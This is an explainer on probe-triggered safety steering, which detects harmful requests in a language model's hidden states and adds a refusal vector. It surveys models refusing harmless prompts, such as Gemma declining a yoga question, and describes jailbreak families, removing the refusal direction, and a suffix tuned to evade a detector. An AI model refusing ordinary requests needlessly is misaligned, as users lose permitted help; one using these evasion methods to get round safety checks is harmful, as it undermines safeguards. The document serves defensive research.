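# Probe-triggered safety steering against harmful requests and jailbreaks

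## What is probe-triggered safety steering?

Probe-triggered safety steering is a method of defending a language model against misuse. A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal state while the model processes a prompt. If the probe detects signs of a harmful request, the defense alters that state to push the model toward refusing. Otherwise, the model runs as it would without the defense.

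A safety-trained chatbot will usually refuse to explain how to steal a parked car. It will sometimes give the same instructions if the user asks for a story in which a retired thief teaches an apprentice and never breaks character. The story prompt is a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises a request to get the model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. An ideal defense makes the model refuse both requests without affecting its answer to a teenager who asks how to steal a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto.

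Models have often refused harmless questions like the teenager's. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 25 questions that use a dangerous phrase in a plainly safe setting. With its original system prompt, the model refused 24 of them outright and partly refused the last. A defense that made a model more reluctant on every prompt would probably stop the thief's story but also increase these refusals, so probe-triggered steering acts only when a probe detects a harmful request.

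### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, or list of numbers, called its hidden state or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result to it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses this total to choose the next token, then starts again with that token included.

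To build a probe, researchers collect hidden states from prompts they have labelled harmful or benign and fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight and adds up the results, giving a score w·h + b. A further step usually converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, so that it can be read as a probability of harm. The trigger is the rule that turns the score into a decision, usually to intervene if the score is above a threshold θ. Probing adds very little computation, because the model has to compute h anyway. The detector described in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) requires one dot product per prompt.

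A steering vector has as many numbers as the model's hidden state, and adding it to the hidden state changes how the model behaves. Steering relies on the observation that, in trained models, traits such as refusal or sentiment correspond roughly to directions in the space of hidden states. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds little computation.

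### The refusal direction

The standard recipe for a vector that controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded hidden states at the tokens that the chat format inserts after the user's text, just before the reply begins. For a given layer and token position, let μ be the average hidden state over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. Then

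r = μ − ν

is the refusal direction. Statisticians would call it a difference in means, and there is no more to it than that. Every combination of layer and position yields its own candidate r, so the team tried the candidates on 64 more prompts and kept the one that best switched refusal on when added and off when removed, while disturbing other behavior least.

Arditi and colleagues tested r in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They added r at every token, at the layer it came from, while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing them. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they erased the direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. So r influences refusal rather than only correlating with it, at least in these models.

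Researchers still use the recipe with small variations. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) rescales r to length one before multiplying it by a chosen strength, and reads the hidden state at the last prompt token in one model and the fifth-from-last token in another. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) applies the recipe to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and specifies that adding a positive multiple of r promotes refusal and adding a negative multiple promotes compliance.

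The phrase "single direction" probably claims too much. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, with safety refusals lying closer to one another than to refusals over a missing capability or an unclear request. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can each control refusal. In the first paper, steering along any of the 11 directions produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so a defender who only needs to control refusal can use any of them. It is less clear what r represents. Arditi and colleagues allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and they described their result as an existence proof.

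### A general formula

Nearly every defense in this area fits one equation:

h' = h + g(h)·α·r

Here h is the hidden state before steering, h' is the hidden state after steering, α is the steering strength, and g(h) scales the steering for the given prompt.

If g is 1 for every prompt, the steering is always-on, which increases refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If the trigger sets g to either 0 or 1, the steering is gated. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) gives an equation of this kind, in which g is 1 when the hidden state is similar enough to a stored pattern for harmful prompts and 0 otherwise. If g can also take values in between, the steering is graded, so that a borderline prompt gets a weaker push than a blatantly harmful one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews several methods that vary the push with the input.

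The formula uses h twice, but the probe often reads one layer while the steering vector is added at another. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), for example, a probe score above 0.3 at one layer triggers the full refusal vector, with α = 1.3, at a later layer. Timing is also a choice. Bosco and Srinivasan decide whether to steer once per prompt and keep that decision for the whole answer. The weights w and the direction r can also point in different directions. Bosco and Srinivasan found that their detector's direction detected harm well, but amplifying it did not control refusal, so they steered along a difference in means instead.

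The effect of a given α depends on the length of r. If r keeps its natural length, α = 1 moves the average harmless hidden state exactly onto the average harmful one, since ν + r = μ. If r is scaled to length one, α = 1 is a shift of one unit, which may be tiny compared with the hidden state itself. A strength of 1.3 in one paper therefore cannot be compared with a strength of 8 in another without knowing how each team scaled its vector. Within any one setup, a weak push may do nothing and a strong one can make the text incoherent, as Lee and colleagues note.

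Two alternative designs do not use the formula. Detect-then-refuse uses the same kind of trigger, but when it fires, the system returns a fixed refusal message instead of steering the model. An input classifier is a separate model that uses the prompt's text to determine whether to block it.

### Attack families

Researchers group jailbreaks into families by how the attacker builds them. In an optimized-suffix attack, a program searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, and the string usually looks like gibberish to a person. Some optimized attacks, such as AutoDAN, produce readable text. *TERM* (2026), a defense paper, includes AutoDAN among the seven attack families in its tests. Role-play attacks give the model a persona, typically an assistant with no scruples. Fictional framing asks for the harmful content within a story or script, as in the example of the thief and his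 apprentice.

People who attack models by hand often use personas and fiction. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classified the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to break a model's safeguards, and found impersonation or a fictional scenario in 51% of them. The participants had little time and no optimization tools, so the figure doesn't reliably predict what a well-equipped attacker would choose.

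With a prefilled answer, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from a start that is already compliant. With prefix injection, the attacker instead uses the prompt to tell the model to open its reply that way. Multi-turn escalation begins with innocent questions and moves toward the harmful one over several messages. *Snare* (2026) describes such attacks as slow and inconsistent between sessions and between models. With an encoded request, the attacker asks the model to decode a hidden instruction and answer it.

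Each of these attacks poses a different problem for a probe. An optimized suffix sits at the end of the prompt, close to the tokens that many probes read. In an escalating conversation, each message may look harmless on its own. A prefilled answer takes effect after the prompt has ended. An attacker who knows about the defense can also tune any of these attacks against the probe itself. Researchers call this an adaptive attack and test it separately.

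### Measures and benchmarks

The main measure of safety is the attack success rate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the fraction of attack prompts whose answers a judge marks as exhibiting the harmful behavior. A lower rate is better for the defender.

A low attack success rate means little on its own, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Its counterpart is over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible, for example when a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between rejecting toxic prompts and rejecting safe ones was 0.89. For most models, greater safety came with more needless refusals, and a defense that reports only a drop in attack success may also have increased them.

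The trigger's true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts on which it fires, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts on which it fires. Both depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Bosco and Srinivasan report an AUROC of 0.99 for a probe on prompts matched for wording and sentence structure, where a classifier using only surface features scored 0.54.

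A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in deployment, where the system has to use a single threshold. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, say 5%, is more informative. Even 5% is a lot for a busy service, since the trigger would fire on 50,000 out of a million benign prompts. Small test sets also make the measured false-positive rate less precise. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* tests on 50 benign prompts, so each false alarm changes the rate by two percentage points.

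The false-positive rate is also different from over-refusal, although papers sometimes use one as a proxy for the other. The trigger can fire on a benign prompt, but the steering may be too weak to change the answer. The model can also refuse a benign prompt because of its training, even when the trigger doesn't fire.

Four prompt sets recur in the experiments. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) by Zou, Wang and colleagues, contains 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve images. XSTest has 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench has 80,000 safe prompts that models may reject, along with about 1,000 especially hard ones and 600 toxic ones as a check. Cui and colleagues noted in 2024 that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly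 all of XSTest's safe questions properly, so a low over-refusal score on XSTest is weaker evidence than the same score on OR-Bench's hard subset.

### Who judges the answers

Studies that produce thousands of answers rarely have people judge whether each one is harmful. Early studies searched for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every answer without one as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model generates could shift the resulting success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Phrase matching also counts useless answers as successes. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that, compared with human judgment, earlier evaluation methods overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less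 capable.

Today the judge is usually a classifier trained for the task or a general language model with grading instructions. Neither is consistently reliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. HarmBench's own classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless, which inflates the measured attack success rate. Three small general models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, which lowers the measured rate. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, so better wording might have narrowed the gap.

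More structured judges do better. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of them. The best was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with human labels on 92.3% of 400 answers. That figure may be slightly inflated because the 400 answers come from the same work that introduced JADES, though JADES also led on a second dataset. Judging is still hard with newer target models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), whose tests include Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used an automated setup that matched human labels on 89% of 600 answers overall but missed a third of the true jailbreaks in biology.

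Errors of this size make it unsafe to compare attack success rates from papers that used different judges. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges gave attack success rates for the same model that differed by about 30% in some cases. Comparisons between defenses are more reliable within one paper that uses one judge, especially if people have checked that judge. Bosco and Srinivasan's four automated judges agreed with one another only 72.8% of the time, but two human raters agreed with the main judge on 94.8% of answers. The mistakes the raters found all made the attacks look more successful than they were.

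## Why can a model's hidden states show harmful intent when the model still complies?

Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it appear to be partly separate computations in a language model. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while leaving signs of harm in the hidden states, where a probe can still detect them. Probe-triggered steering depends on this separation. If recognition and refusal relied on the same signal, any jailbreak that suppressed the refusal would also hide the harm from the probe.

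### Two positions in the prompt

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compares hidden states at two tokens in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The first is the last token of the user's instruction. The second is the last of the template tokens, which are the chat-format tokens that follow the instruction. The model has processed the whole request by either token, so both hidden states can carry information about all of it.

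Deleting the template tokens that follow the instruction lowered the refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3. The models seem to form part of the refusal only after the request, while they process the template.

Ordinary prompts can't show what each position represents, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Harm and refusal nearly always coincide. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. At each layer, the team averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests to get a center c₁, did the same for accepted harmless requests to get c₂, and scored each mistake by

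s(h) = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A positive score means the prompt lies closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the last instruction token, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. Harmful requests that the models answered mostly scored positive, and harmless requests that they refused mostly scored negative. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the hidden states grouped by whether the model refused. This grouping appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

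### Two directions

Groupings like these are correlations, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They computed two directions as differences between mean hidden states. The harmfulness direction runs from harmless to harmful requests at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction runs from accepted to refused requests at the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were close to perpendicular.

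Adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a signal of harm is sometimes not enough to cause a refusal. That would also explain why Bosco and Srinivasan detected harm along one direction but had to steer along another.

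Since both directions can cause refusals, the team needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. They appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If steering made the model interpret a harmless request as harmful, its answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction caused this change, while steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". When the requests were harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

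The comparison is flawed because the two interventions differ in more than direction. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to every token in the prompt because it had almost no effect when applied only to the earlier tokens. Still, that weak effect fits the idea that refusal forms late.

How far the harmfulness and refusal directions separate also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* (2026) finds that they are tightly coupled in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones. It finds a similar structure in five model families. Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof and tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

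### What jailbreaks leave readable

Zhao and colleagues then scored successful jailbreaks for harm at the last instruction token and for refusal at the last template token. Optimized suffixes and jailbreak templates, such as personas, generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion prompts, which argue for the request by, for example, presenting a plan to hack a government database as an educational exercise, sometimes made the harm score negative too. A probe has little to detect in that case, and a long conversation may have the same effect.

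The team's detector, Latent Guard, flags a prompt if the prompt's average harm score across layers is positive. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that it flagged.

| Jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasion | 42% | 65% | 75% |

The models' hidden states almost always showed that a request was harmful when the jailbreak used a suffix. When it used a template or an argument, the result depended on the model. Qwen2 did worst on the templates that the other two models handled without difficulty.

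The harmfulness direction also varied with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. A detector fitted to some harms may therefore miss others. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, whose texts are mostly not instructions, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard caught 20% to 51% of the unsafe examples, depending on the category. After the team added a small number of examples from the category being tested, it caught 83% to 95%.

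Fine-tuning changed the models' behavior more than their harm signal. Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then began to accept new harmful requests, but their harm scores on those requests barely changed.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests whether a detector responds to harm or to an upcoming refusal in a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked reply and fills it in over several steps. The detector's median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.008 for harmless requests that it refused. A detector of upcoming refusals would have scored the refused requests higher. However, a tenth of the harmless refusals scored about 0.92 or higher, so the detector probably responds to refusal to some extent as well.

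### From recognition to refusal

A layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces recognition of harm to attention in the early layers and refusal to the MLPs. It also finds that a linear probe can detect harm in base models, which have had no instruction training. In the instruction-trained versions, the MLPs push toward refusal more strongly and more specifically on harmful prompts. Safety training therefore seems mainly to connect an existing ability to recognize harm with refusal, and a jailbreak can break that connection.

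In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested the connection in models that skip some layers to save computation. They trained a separate linear probe on the last prompt token's hidden state at each layer. At layer 16 of 32, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 on held-out prompts. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 detected harm but the model still gave a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then tested whether skipping a single later layer while the model processed the prompt changed its response. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, and the layer-16 probe scored it as clearly harmful. The model refused when it ran layer 21 but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. Layer 21 comes after the probe, so skipping it could not have affected the probe's score.

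Such reversals were rare. Among cases where two automated judges agreed, skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left 170 unchanged. Running a layer the model would otherwise have skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. These counts show that a refusal can fail after the model has registered the harm. They are too small to show how often jailbreaks work this way, and attackers cannot choose which layers a hosted model runs.

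Li and Harris read harm from the last template token in the prompt, even though Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states there group by refusal. Both results can hold, because a trained probe can find information other than what mainly separates the hidden states. A defender therefore doesn't have to read the last instruction token, but a simple average-based detector at the last template token may measure refusal instead of harm.

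### Refusal trajectories

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a prompt a refusal originates. They used causal tracing, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In their first example, they ran a small Qwen2.5 model on a question about making a bomb and saved its hidden states. They then ran it on the same question about a cake, replaced the hidden states at one token across three consecutive layers with the saved ones, and checked whether the model refused.

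Copying the hidden states from the harmful word caused refusals, starting in the early layers. At the token right after it, the effect was negligible in the early layers and peaked in the middle ones. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory, and they also found it in an average over 40 pairs of prompts. In another test, with 160 pairs on Llama 3.2 3B, copying from the token after the harmful word caused refusals in over 60% of cases at the best layer, compared with about 30% for the last token.

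An attacker who adds a suffix after a request cannot change the hidden states within the request, because in these models a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The suffix can only affect the hidden states that come later, including the last token's. A persona or story placed before the request can change the hidden states within it, because every later hidden state can depend on that earlier text.

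Hu and colleagues built SALO, a detector that uses the whole trajectory. It takes the hidden states of every prompt token in a band of middle layers, passes small filters over neighboring layers and tokens, and keeps the strongest response. This last step matters because the signal occupies only a few positions. When the team averaged the responses instead, detection of AutoDAN attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100% to zero. They trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks, and set its threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate on XSTest.

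With that threshold, SALO flagged 85% of optimized-suffix attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, while a detector that projected the last token onto a fixed refusal direction flagged 0.4%. The attack explains only part of this gap, because the projection flagged only 13% of plain harmful requests at the same false-positive rate. An ordinary trained linear probe flagged 64% of the suffix attacks.

The 85% is also weaker evidence than it looks because Llama 3.1 8B resisted 88% of these attacks without a defense, so the attacks that SALO missed could include every one that worked. Mistral 7B is a better test because it resisted only 3% of AutoDAN attacks without a defense. SALO flagged 99% of all AutoDAN attacks on Mistral, so the harm was readable from the hidden states for nearly all the prompts that succeeded.

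SALO still requires the model to recognize the harm. If a request is encoded, for example in Base64, and the model does not work out what it means, the trajectory may not form.

### Harmful intent and jailbreak signatures

A trigger may learn to detect harmful intent or the features that jailbreak prompts share regardless of what they ask for, depending largely on its training data. Latent Guard and SALO were trained on harmful and harmless requests, so they are closer to intent triggers.

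*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) trains a signature trigger on a public dataset of jailbreak and benign prompts. The jailbreaks are mostly personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, with no optimized suffixes. For each layer of eight models, the paper compresses the activations into 20 numbers per prompt and trains a small classifier on them. The classifiers separate jailbreaks from benign prompts well from the early layers onward, even in base models with no safety training, so the signature doesn't depend on a refusal mechanism. It may not depend on harm either, because long instructions to stay in character are distinctive text whether or not the request is harmful.

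They also used the classifier to trigger a defense on an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose safety behavior had been removed. Whenever a layer's jailbreak probability exceeded 0.7, the model bypassed that layer. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled replies as blocked, and the model still answered 94 of 100 benign prompts normally. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defense would work against unfamiliar attacks. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through used personas or role-play.

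Signature triggers and intent triggers should fail on different prompts. Suppose a user takes the story about the retired thief and his apprentice and asks the thief to explain how to bake bread. A signature trigger may fire because the template is familiar, but an intent trigger should stay off because the request is harmless. If the user drops the story and asks directly how to steal a parked car, an intent trigger should fire, but a signature trigger has no template to detect. Missing the direct request may matter little if the model already refuses such requests, as Zhao and colleagues' three models did at least 96% of the time on AdvBench. It would matter a great deal in an abliterated model.

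Accuracy on a standard test may not show whether a probe detects harmful intent or something correlated with it. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset use jailbreak templates and none of the benign ones do, a probe can score perfectly by detecting templates. Testing it on benign requests with jailbreak templates and harmful requests without them would show which one it detects.

*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) tries to avoid the template's effect by extracting and scoring the parts of the text that carry the user's intention. Its harm score is the projection onto Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, mostly measures refusal. The extraction may compensate for this, because the refusal signal could return once the text that suppressed it is removed.

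### Readable signals and causes

A probe can detect a signal that doesn't determine the model's response. Kadali and Papalexakis say that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to detect doesn't necessarily cause them to work. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), when answers were prefilled, a probe could predict with an AUC of 0.85 whether the model would refuse or comply, but steering along the refuse-or-comply direction restored at most 7% of refusals. Hu and colleagues used causal tracing to show that copying certain hidden states into another prompt is enough to produce a refusal, but this doesn't establish that the model needs those states to refuse.

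A trigger can work even if the signal it reads doesn't cause the model's behavior, as long as that signal keeps accompanying harmful requests. But an attacker may be able to remove such a signal and still get the harmful answer. Hu and colleagues tested this on 70 harmful prompts with a suffix optimized both to jailbreak Qwen2.5 7B and to lower SALO's score. Detection fell from 99% to 84%, but the share of prompts that got harmful answers also fell, from 26% to 7%, often because the suffix had destroyed the meaning of the request. Only one prompt, which asked for a review of a product the writer had never used, both evaded SALO and got an answer that the team counted as harmful. The attack ran for only 50 optimization steps, so a longer one might do better.

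## How does a probe switch refusal steering on?

The simplest trigger is a binary gate that applies the refusal vector either at full strength or not at all. Researchers usually build the gate and the vector separately and combine them only when the model runs.

### Building the gate

Training a probe starts with prompts labelled harmful or benign. The harmful ones often come from AdvBench or from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 45 categories. The benign ones often come from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions such as correcting a sentence. A probe needs few examples. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 64 prompts of each kind. Lee and colleagues used 4,050 of each for their system, CAST, but found that performance soon levelled off as they added data. The content of the prompts probably matters more than their number. The benign set should include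 safe questions that sound dangerous and safe requests inside jailbreak templates, or the probe may learn to detect only alarming words and familiar templates.

The builder then chooses which layer and token position the probe reads. They run each prompt through the model once, save the hidden states, fit a probe at each candidate location, and keep the one that best separates prompts outside the training set. The probe's layer should come before the layer where steering begins, or the decision comes too late to steer the first pass. Some systems read the last token and others average over the whole prompt. Lee and colleagues warn that an average may pick up differences in prompt length.

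The probe's score then becomes a probability,

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function.

To set the threshold θ, the builder scores benign prompts that were not used in training and decides what false-positive rate to accept. For a rate of 1% on 1,000 such prompts, the builder sets θ just below the tenth-highest score, then checks how many held-out harmful prompts score above it.

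Published systems often skip this step and choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags. Lee and colleagues do this on their training data, and so does *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which runs CAST as a baseline. But F1 depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. A gate that fires on 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones has an F1 of 0.95 on a balanced set. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, about 50 of every 51 alarms from the same gate are false. Even a threshold set on held-out prompts may not carry over to real traffic.

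The builder needs a separate test to choose the refusal direction r. Like Arditi and colleagues, the builder chooses r by its effect on the model's answers rather than by how well it separates prompts.

The last setting is the strength α. The builder raises it on harmful prompts until the model refuses reliably, and stops before the text turns repetitive or incoherent. The right value varies widely between models. Lee and colleagues, searching by hand, chose 1.1 for Zephyr Beta and 26 for Danube 3 Chat. The number of steered layers also matters, because the shifts add up. Wang and colleagues add a vector of length one at 12 layers with α = 4, which totals 48 units if the vectors all point the same way. For gated steering, *PatchBench* (2026) reuses the strength it chose for always-on steering. That strength may be too low, since always-on steering has to be weak enough that the model still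 answers benign prompts properly.

In pseudocode, with the probe at layer l and steering at a later layer m:

```
SETUP
for each candidate layer and token position:
    fit a probe on the training prompts
keep the probe (w, b) that best separates the validation prompts
θ = score that only the accepted share of held-out benign prompts exceeds
r = refusal direction for layer m, chosen by its effect on answers
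α = smallest strength that gives clear refusals and coherent text

FOR EACH PROMPT
run the prompt through the model up to layer l
p = sigmoid(w · h + b)
if p > θ: g = 1
else:     g = 0
run the remaining layers, adding g · α · r at layer m
repeat until the answer ends:
    choose the next token
    run it through the model, adding g · α · r at layer m
```

The gate makes one decision per prompt. CAST checks the condition during the first pass and, if the condition holds, adds the refusal vector in every later pass.

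### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the hidden states have three numbers instead of thousands. The probe has weights w = (2, −1, 1) and bias b = −2, and the threshold is θ = 0.7. The refusal direction is r = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and the strength is α = 5. For simplicity, suppose the model refuses whenever the projection of its hidden state at the steering layer onto r is greater than 3, although real models have no such sharp cutoff.

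The first prompt is the story in which a retired thief teaches an apprentice to steal a car. At the probe's layer, its hidden state is (1.8, 0.4, 0.3), so the score is

2 × 1.8 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 2 = 1.5

and p = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. This is above 0.7, so the gate opens. At the steering layer, the hidden state is (1.2, −0.5, 0.5), whose projection onto r is only 0.1. Without a defense, the model would tell the story. The defense adds 5r = (0, 3, 4), which gives (1.2, 2.5, 4.5). The projection rises to 5.1, and the model refuses.

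The second prompt is the teenager's question about stealing a car in Grand Theft Auto. Its hidden state at the probe's layer is (0.9, 0.7, 0.1). The score is −0.8 and p ≈ 0.31, so the gate stays closed. At the steering layer, the hidden state (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) keeps its projection of 0.2, and the model answers. Always-on steering would have raised that projection to 5.2 and caused a needless refusal.

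In this example, steering along the probe's own direction, w, would work poorly because the cosine similarity between w and r is only about 0.08. Moving the first prompt's hidden state five units along w would raise its projection onto r from 0.1 to about 0.5, far short of the 3 needed for refusal. Reaching 3 would take more than 35 units, and a push that large would probably make a real model's text incoherent before it caused a refusal.

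### Why the best detector is rarely the best steering vector

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose that the harmful and harmless hidden states have averages μ and ν and the same spread around them, described by a covariance matrix Σ. For bell-shaped groups, the best linear separator is then

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − ν)

while the usual refusal direction is r = μ − ν. The two differ because a classifier gives more weight to coordinates with little noise. Take two invented coordinates. The groups differ by 4 on the first, which has a variance of 16, and by 1 on the second, which has a variance of 0.25. Then r = (4, 1), but w is proportional to (0.25, 4), and their cosine similarity is only 0.30. The probe relies mostly on the second coordinate because it is cleaner, even if later layers respond mainly to the first.

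The other reason is that a probe can read a signal that doesn't cause refusal. For example, in InferAligner, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model without safety training, for finance, medicine and mathematics. For each fine-tuned model, they computed the difference between its average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. This vector worked well enough to run the gate, but adding it did not effectively reduce harmful answers. Subtracting it did, but the answers became unclear or irrelevant and scored around 3 on a five-point safety scale.

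The team then took the same kind of vector from Llama 2 Chat, the safety-trained version of the same base model. Adding that vector to the fine-tuned models produced clear refusals. The fine-tuned models probably lacked the link that safety training creates between recognizing harm and refusing, so a stronger signal of harm did not make them refuse.

Lee and colleagues use different data for the condition vector and the refusal vector to keep them separate. They derive the condition vector from harmful and harmless prompts. For the refusal vector, they take 100 harmless instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", and pair each with openings that refuse and openings that comply. Since the instructions are the same on both sides, the refusal vector should represent refusal and not the topic.

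The directions don't always have different effects, as Zhao and colleagues found when they steered Llama 3, so a builder has to test a candidate vector on the model it will steer.

### Four ways to build the switch

InferAligner and CAST established this approach in 2024. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) then introduced SafeSwitch, and *Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026) introduced FFN-guided activation steering (FGAS). The four systems differ in nearly every component.

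| System | What it reads | When it fires | What it switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferAligner | Hidden state of the last prompt token | Projection onto the harm direction passes the training average | Refusal vector from a safety-trained model |
| CAST | Hidden state at one layer, usually early | Similarity to a condition vector passes a tuned threshold | Refusal vector at several layers |
| SafeSwitch | Final-layer hidden states, including three answer tokens | Estimated chance of a harmful answer exceeds 0.5 | Retrained output weights |
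| FGAS | MLP outputs averaged over the prompt | Prompt is closer to the harmful average than to the benign one by a tuned margin | Refusal vector at one or more later layers |

InferAligner's threshold is the average projection of all its training prompts. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, this puts the boundary halfway between the two groups. On 500 jailbreak prompts, built from 10 templates and 50 harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 48.2% to 0.2% in the finance model and from 42.2% to 0% in the mathematics model. Accuracy on each model's specialist tasks stayed the same to a tenth of a point. Those tasks include math problems and medical exam questions, which look nothing like harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence about over-refusal. Wang and colleagues chose the steering strength using 40 instructions from the harmful test set, so the safety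 results may be slightly optimistic.

CAST measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and its projection onto the condition vector. A grid search finds the best layer and threshold, and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, CAST checks layer 7 and turns refusal steering on when the similarity is below 0.048. With CAST, seven models refused 70% to 91% of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts and 2% to 7% of Alpaca prompts. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate on the harmful prompts rose from 19% to 83%.

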